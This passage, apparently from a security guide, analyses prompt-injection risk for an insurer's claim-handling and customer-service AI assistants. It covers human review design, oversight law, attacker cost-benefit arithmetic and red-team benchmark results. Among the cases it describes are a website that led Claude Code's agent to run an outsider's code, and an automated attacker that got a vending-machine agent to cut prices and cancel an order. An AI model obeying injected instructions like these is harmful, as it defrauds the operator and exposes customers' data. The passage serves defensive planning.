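| What the handler reads | Caught | Missed | Wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The originals for every claim | 5 | 5 | £200,000 |
| The originals for a random half of claims | 3 | 7 | £280,000 |
| The originals only where the assistant expresses doubt | 1 | 9 | £360,000 |
| Only the summaries | 1 | 9 | £360,000 |

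The third row covers the case where the injection has removed any sign of doubt from all ten recommendations. The handler may still open hundreds of files a year, but will open none of the manipulated ones. If the summaries contained nothing odd, a handler who read only summaries would miss all ten.

The insurer can compare this with the cost of reading the original claims. On the earlier invented figures, ten malicious claims arrive each year and a quarter of the injections corrupt the recommendation, so ten manipulated recommendations would take four years to build up. The yearly loss is £50,000 if the handler reads the originals and £90,000 if they read only the summaries. The earlier estimate of £20,000 assumed a handler who catches four out of five, which seems optimistic given the experiments on automation bias. Reading the originals for all 2,000 claims, at half an hour each and £25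 an hour, costs £25,000 a year and saves £40,000. It would also catch ordinary fraud and honest mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

### A review that adds protection

The handler should see the original documents beside the summary, with each statement in the summary linked to the page that supports it. The links won't show what the summary leaves out, so ordinary software should also list every document in the file and mark those the summary never cites. In the earlier example, it would mark the engineer's report. For the largest claims, the handler should record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation.

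The approval screen should show the exact amount and recipient, as OWASP's draft rules require, and also whether the account details changed recently. These facts should come from the system that will carry out the action. Claude Code's automated check follows a similar principle. It receives the user's messages and the proposed command, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanation so that a persuasive explanation can't get a bad command approved. A human reviewer may need some explanation, but it should come after the facts.

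Fixed rules should select the few cases that a person reviews. A payment to a new account or above a set amount could always go to a person, while software handles routine appointments within its limits. The model's confidence should never exempt a case from review, for the reason in the third row of the table. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining cases gives the insurer a chance of finding attacks that its rules didn't anticipate.

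Reviewers also need time. Reading 2,000 claim files a year at half an hour each takes 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time job. If the insurer expects a decision every five minutes, it has in effect told its handlers to rely on the summary. Handlers also need the authority to reject the assistant's advice. If they have to write a justification for rejecting it, but not for accepting it, they have a reason to accept it. If nobody reviews a claim in time, it should stay unpaid until someone does.

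Planted test cases show whether the review works. Real manipulated recommendations appear only two or three times a year in this example, so a handler might go for years without knowingly seeing one. The insurer could add 40 invented claims a year with false recommendations, and set the payment system to reject their claim numbers in case a handler approves one. If handlers caught 20 of the 40, the true catch rate would probably be between 34% and 66%. That range rules out the 10% catch rate of a handler who reads only summaries, but it is too wide to show whether a small change to the screen has helped. Handlers should know that test cases exist, and the insurer should use the results to improve the process before it blames anyone.

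For irreversible decisions, a second person should review the case without seeing the first person's decision. If the second reviewer catches half of what the first one misses, the yearly loss falls from £50,000 to £25,000. But reviewing every claim twice costs another £25,000, so it would only break even. The insurer should reserve second reviews for the largest claims and for payments it couldn't recover. If both reviewers start from the same summary, they may well miss the same claims, which would make the second review much less useful.

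### Controls that stay in place under the reviewer

A reviewer who catches half of the manipulated claims can't replace a production system's controls. The decision assistant should still be unable to make payments, send messages or change the evidence in a claim file. It should process each claim in a fresh session, so that an injection in one claimant's documents can't affect another claim. It should have access only to the claim it is processing, and its output should not load external images or links.

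Screening should stay too, since, going by the earlier figures, large claims produce few enough flags for a handler to check them all. Visible and extracted text should be compared at the same stage. The handler should check the originals for any flagged claim and still give unflagged claims the normal review.

A payment system should enforce its own limits on an agent's payments even when an employee has approved a larger amount. For the most serious payments, it can also require two separate approvals.

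David C suggests that logs may need to include the model's full input and output. For the decision assistant, a full record is the only way to work out later why a recommendation was wrong, since there may be no unusual tool call. The logs will contain medical details, so the insurer has to restrict access to them and delete them on schedule.

### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,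 authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices.

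The CV screener therefore has until December 2027. The insurer's decision assistant may not count as high-risk, because the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention the payment of claims. The insurer's lawyers should check this, since the legal category is a poor guide to how much a manipulated claim would cost.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based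 on health data, which many of the insurer's files contain. An insurer that deals only with UK customers would instead follow the UK's version, which Parliament amended in 2025.

Adding a person to the process doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An insurer whose handlers almost always follow the assistant's recommendation could face the same argument.

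Both laws mainly protect the people a decision affects, such as a rejected applicant or an honest claimant. A dishonest claimant who receives £40,000 has no reason to complain, so the insurer can't count on a legal challenge to expose that kind of manipulation.

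## Making attacks cost more than they return

A claimant who expects an injection to take more effort than it is worth has little reason to try one, even if it might work. Security engineers call the effort of getting past a protection its work factor. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed applying this idea from physical security to computers. The designer compares the work factor with the attacker's resources. For example, a four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types one every five seconds needs up to about 26 days to try them all, but a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

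Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this calculation often fails for computers, because an attacker may get in through a software mistake, and nobody can say how long finding one will take. Prompt injection has the same problem. Testers can count how many attempts one attacker needed, but they can't calculate how many the next will need because there is no complete list of injections to try. The comparison still shows which changes would make an attack less attractive.

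### When an attack pays

An attack is worth trying, for someone who wants money, if

chance of success × value > preparation + attempts × cost per attempt + expected cost of being caught

The chance of success is the chance that at least one attempt works. The value is what the attacker gains, which can be far less than the harm to the victim. The expected cost of being caught is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the attacker would lose if caught.

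Suppose a dishonest claimant puts an injection in a £40,000 claim (all the figures for the insurer and its attackers are invented). A 5% chance of success makes the attempt worth £2,000 on average. Preparing the injection costs £200 and submitting the claim costs £50. A 10% chance of being caught and losing £15,000 adds another £1,500. The total is £1,750, so the attack is just worth making. If the insurer doubles the chance of catching the claimant, the total rises to £3,250 and the attack loses money on average.

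A thief who wants files from the customer-service assistant faces different costs. A stolen claim file costs the insurer £2,000 but might sell for only £20. If an injection works 5% of the time and an email costs 1p to send, each email earns about £1 on average. Preparing the attack costs £500, so the thief has to send about 500 emails to break even. If the insurer blocks the thief after 100 emails, the thief loses about £400, even though each email is still as likely to work.

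Each control changes a different part of the attacker's calculation:

| Control | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Model training, filters and human review | Lower chance of success per attempt |
| Limits on files, recipients and payments | Lower value of a success |
| Rate limits | Fewer attempts in a given time |
| Verified accounts | Higher cost per attempt, and a greater chance of being caught |
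| Detection of repeated probing | Fewer attempts, and a greater chance of being caught |
| Quick repair | Less time to profit from a working attack before preparing a new one |

Controls on the success rate and controls on the cost of an attempt strengthen each other. If an attacker keeps trying until something works, and each attempt has the same independent chance, then

average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate per attempt

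The table leaves out preparation and the risk of being caught:

| What each attempt requires | 10% succeed | 1% succeed | 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated email (1p) | 10p | £1 | £10 |
| A new verified account (£5) | £50 | £500 | £5,000 |
| A new insurance policy (£300) | £3,000 | £30,000 | £300,000 |

If each attempt costs a penny, a £20 file is still worth stealing when a filter stops 99.9% of attempts. Requiring a new account for each attempt makes stealing the file unprofitable at all three success rates. For a £40,000 payout, an attack is worthwhile in every case except the last.

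### How repeated attempts add up

For tests with no successes, the earlier calculation used the chance that n independent attempts all fail. The attacker cares about the opposite, the chance that at least one works:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, that is 4.9% for five attempts and 63% for 100.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much weaker than others. If one of ten assistants fails against 10% of attacks and the other nine resist every attack, the average success rate is 1%. But 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because they will almost certainly break the weak one and never break the others.

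Anthropic found a similar pattern in tests of Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026 in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, and the 2,600 attempts in the other scenarios all failed. If the chance of success had been the same in every scenario, about nine of them would have had at least one successful attack.

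Attempts can also be too similar to count as separate evidence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study comparing two automated attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tested it with new attacks. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the one trained on the smaller collection failed in 11. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, partly because their checks for variety measured differences in wording.

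Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who may learn from each failure. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, successes mostly rose in proportion to attempts. But the success rate against several models increased partway through, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and reused it.

### Results after one attempt and after many

Some published results show how much persistence helps. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. VentureBeat reports a computer-use test from the Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026. The last three rows come from Anthropic's July card and use a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection. The final column shows what the one-attempt rate would imply if attempts were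 independent and equally likely to succeed:

| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Older Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Computer use, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
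| Newer Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

Repeated attempts raised attackers' chance of success in every test, though by less than if each attempt were independent. With safeguards on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts fell, but only to 57.1%.

Results from different tests in the table aren't comparable, because the attacks and scenarios changed. Comparisons between companies' models are limited even within the newer benchmark, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. The benchmark uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to a particular model.

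In OpenAI's own tests, reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall from 98% to 19%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

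OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A company that chose a model from either set of results could easily pick the wrong one for its own application.

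Rankings also change when an attacker can hold a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers an outside test of 15 models, in which the attacker wrote to the model directly instead of hiding text in a document. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks and 24.7% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, the success rate was 64.9% for single messages and only 30.9% over several turns. Someone who emails the insurer's customer-service assistant can read its reply and adjust the next message, so single-message tests aren't enough for that system.

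A skilled attacker may need very few attempts. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then attacked it with his own method and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. He set up a website so that an ordinary request to summarise it led the agent, through a series of reasonable-looking steps, to run his code. He did this without ever telling the model to do anything harmful. Nearly all the effort in an attack like this goes into preparing it.

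There is little evidence of what that preparation costs. Dziemian and colleagues' competition offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 in prize money for each. That figure excludes the participants' time, and people who attack models for fun may accept far less money than a criminal would. The number of attempts per success is a better guide. Based on the success rates given earlier, it was about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

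### Raising the attacker's costs

Rate limits slow an attacker down. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions, which would take about a week at one a minute and give defenders time to notice. But OWASP also estimates that prompt injection may need only dozens to hundreds of attempts, and at that rate 100 attempts take less than two hours. The insurer therefore needs a much stricter limit. If its assistant answered each sender at most five times a day and passed further emails to employees, a sender would need 20 days to get 100 automatic replies, and few honest customers would notice the limit.

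This limit is nearly useless if the attacker can create new email addresses for free. OWASP therefore recommends making accounts harder to obtain, for example through identity checks, and limiting total use. If the assistant replied automatically only to policyholders who had logged in, an attacker would have to buy a policy or steal a login. The insurer would also know which account to block. But an honest customer may forward a repair estimate containing an injection from a garage that has no account, so the insurer should also track which garage each document came from.

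David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. If the customer-service assistant tries to open a second claim file and software blocks it, the insurer should find out which email led to the attempt. A blocked call is usually better evidence than a suspicious phrase, because ordinary work should rarely require a forbidden action. OWASP also suggests looking for series of slightly different inputs from the same user.

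Detection doesn't need to be very reliable to help. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of exposing the attacker, who then loses access for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being exposed is

1% ÷ (1% + 5%) ≈ 17%

With unlimited attempts and no detection, the attacker would eventually succeed. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't return with a new account, so detection depends on verification. It also helps to respond in stages. The insurer could first stop sending automatic replies to a suspicious sender, and close the account only after an employee has reviewed the evidence. Pfister and colleagues also recommend defences that adapt to a user's behaviour.

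Quick repair reduces the time an attacker has to profit. Suppose an attack costs £3,000 to develop and earns £200 a day. It earns £6,000 if the insurer takes 30 days to fix the weakness, but only £600 if it takes three. Retraining can make an old technique much less useful. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a technique that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The insurer can't retrain a commercial model itself, so it needs repairs it can make within hours, such as removing a tool or tightening a limit.

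Reducing the payoff works even if every injection succeeds. If the customer must confirm any new bank account by phone before it can receive a payout, changing the account number in the claim file gains the attacker very little. The decision assistant is harder to protect this way, because the payoff is the claim payment itself. But claimants have to give the insurer their names and bank details, so a higher chance of being caught can deter them. The insurer can keep the original documents, audit a sample of paid claims and tell claimants that it checks files for hidden text. A dishonest garage is harder to deter, since it can blame the customer or a software fault.

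### How attackers bring the cost down

Rate limits and monitoring affect only the attempts that reach the insurer. An attacker can open an account with the same model provider, guess roughly what the insurer's instructions say, and practise there unnoticed. OWASP notes that attacks developed on a similar model may need no practice on the target.

OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and tested it on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. According to Help Net Security, GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A limit on failed attempts at the live machine would not have affected the practice in the simulation.

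An attacker can practise on a different model from the one they are targeting. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks across the models in their competition. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore benefits from practising on a strong model, and a company using a weaker one should include in its own tests attacks that have beaten stronger models.

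Practising different wordings doesn't help an attacker get past deterministic controls. To get past a rule in the payment system, the attacker would have to find a flaw in it or compromise an account the insurer trusts.

Reusing an attack spreads the cost of preparing it over many victims. Anthropic warns that a single injection in a public web page or shared document can affect any agent that reads it. If an attack costs £5,000 to prepare and works on 1,000 companies, preparation costs £5 per company. A small company that no attacker would bother to study can therefore still be hit by an attack written for someone else. The strategy that worked in 21 of the competition's scenarios came from a single participant, whose 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded against nine models.

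Training a model on more varied attacks makes this kind of reuse harder. The researchers in Zorz's article built a system called PIPETTE, which rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and then trains the defending model on the results. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers who revised their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. These results suggest that the training wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but most attackers would have to do more than reuse existing attacks.

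Automated attackers make it cheaper to revise attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios modelled on Dziemian and colleagues' competition, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training jobs, which few criminals could afford, and it keeps the model internal. But training is a one-off cost. Anyone who had a comparable attacker would pay only for computing time on each attempt, so defences that rely on an attacker getting tired or bored would lose much of their value.

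### Is blocking 99% of attacks enough?

Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failure in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* similarly calls a 1% attack success rate, which Anthropic measured with an adaptive attacker, "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The objection is stronger at scale, because if a million agents read the same injected page and 1% follow it, the attacker controls 10,000 of them.

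Attackers have limited budgets, so a defence can deter some of them without blocking every attack. If every attack would work on an unprotected system, a defence that blocks 99% raises the average number of attempts per success from one to 100. At £5 an attempt, the average cost of stealing a £20 file rises from £5 to £500, so a thief will probably look for an easier target. But an attacker who stands to gain £40,000 would still profit after spending £500. And if each attempt costs only a penny, the defence raises the average cost to £1, so stealing the £20 file would still be profitable.

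A 99% block rate can therefore be good enough where successful attacks are worth little and attempts are expensive, but not where the payout is large or an attacker can probe the target cheaply and without limit. The rate also has to hold up against attackers who adapt to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences suggest that many advertised rates won't.

Some attackers aren't interested in profit. A person with a grudge may only want to embarrass the insurer, and a hostile government might spend far more than £500 to read one politician's medical report. The insurer can't reliably deter such attackers by making attacks more expensive, so it needs to limit what a successful injection can reach.

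### The Gordon–Loeb model

The defender must also decide how much to spend. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a well-known model of this decision in 2002. In it, a company faces an attack with probability t. The attack succeeds with probability v and, if it succeeds, costs the company L. The company's expected loss is E = t × v × L, the same kind of average as the yearly expected loss calculated earlier for each of the insurer's systems.

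In the model, spending on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each extra pound lowers it by less than the one before. The threat t and the loss L stay fixed. The company makes one decision for one period and cares only about average costs, so it chooses the level of spending that minimises the sum of that spending and the remaining expected loss.

A simple version shows where the model's famous limit comes from. Suppose each extra pound removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. After spending z, the expected loss is E × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The total cost is lowest when

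z = ln(kE) ÷ k

If kE is 1 or less, the protection isn't worth buying. Otherwise, the best spending as a share of the original expected loss is

z ÷ E = ln(kE) ÷ (kE)

This share can't exceed 1/e, or about 37%. It is small both when protection is barely worth buying and when protection is so effective that a little is enough. Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit for two broad families of curves, but other researchers later found curves that satisfy the model's basic assumptions and justify spending more.

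On the insurer's figures, the limit is about £370 a year for customer service, where the expected loss is £1,000, and £7,400 for decisions, where the expected loss is £20,000. The best amount to spend could be much lower. The £5,000 control described earlier, which halves the attack success rate, would be within the limit for decisions but not for customer service.

The ceiling for decisions depends heavily on what handlers would otherwise read. If they would read only the summaries, the expected loss is the £90,000 calculated earlier and the ceiling rises to about £33,000. Reading every original claim file costs £25,000, which is within that limit.

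Prompt injection fits the model only loosely, mainly because the model assumes a fixed threat, while attackers respond to what the defender does. A control that makes attacks unprofitable will also reduce their number, so it is worth more than it would be against a fixed threat.

The curve also probably isn't smooth. A rule that payouts go only to confirmed accounts might take a few days to program and remove most of the risk from a changed account number. A second filter might cost more and do almost nothing against an adaptive attacker. The insurer can't measure the curve well either, since the measured attack success rate for one product can go from 0% to 60% or more when a different person tests it.

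The assumption that only average costs matter works for losses that a company can easily absorb. An insurer might reasonably pay more than the model recommends to avoid a small chance of losing thousands of files at once. The model also includes only the company's own losses. If a stranger reads a customer's medical report, the customer may suffer harm that the insurer never pays for, so spending based only on the insurer's losses will give that customer too little protection.
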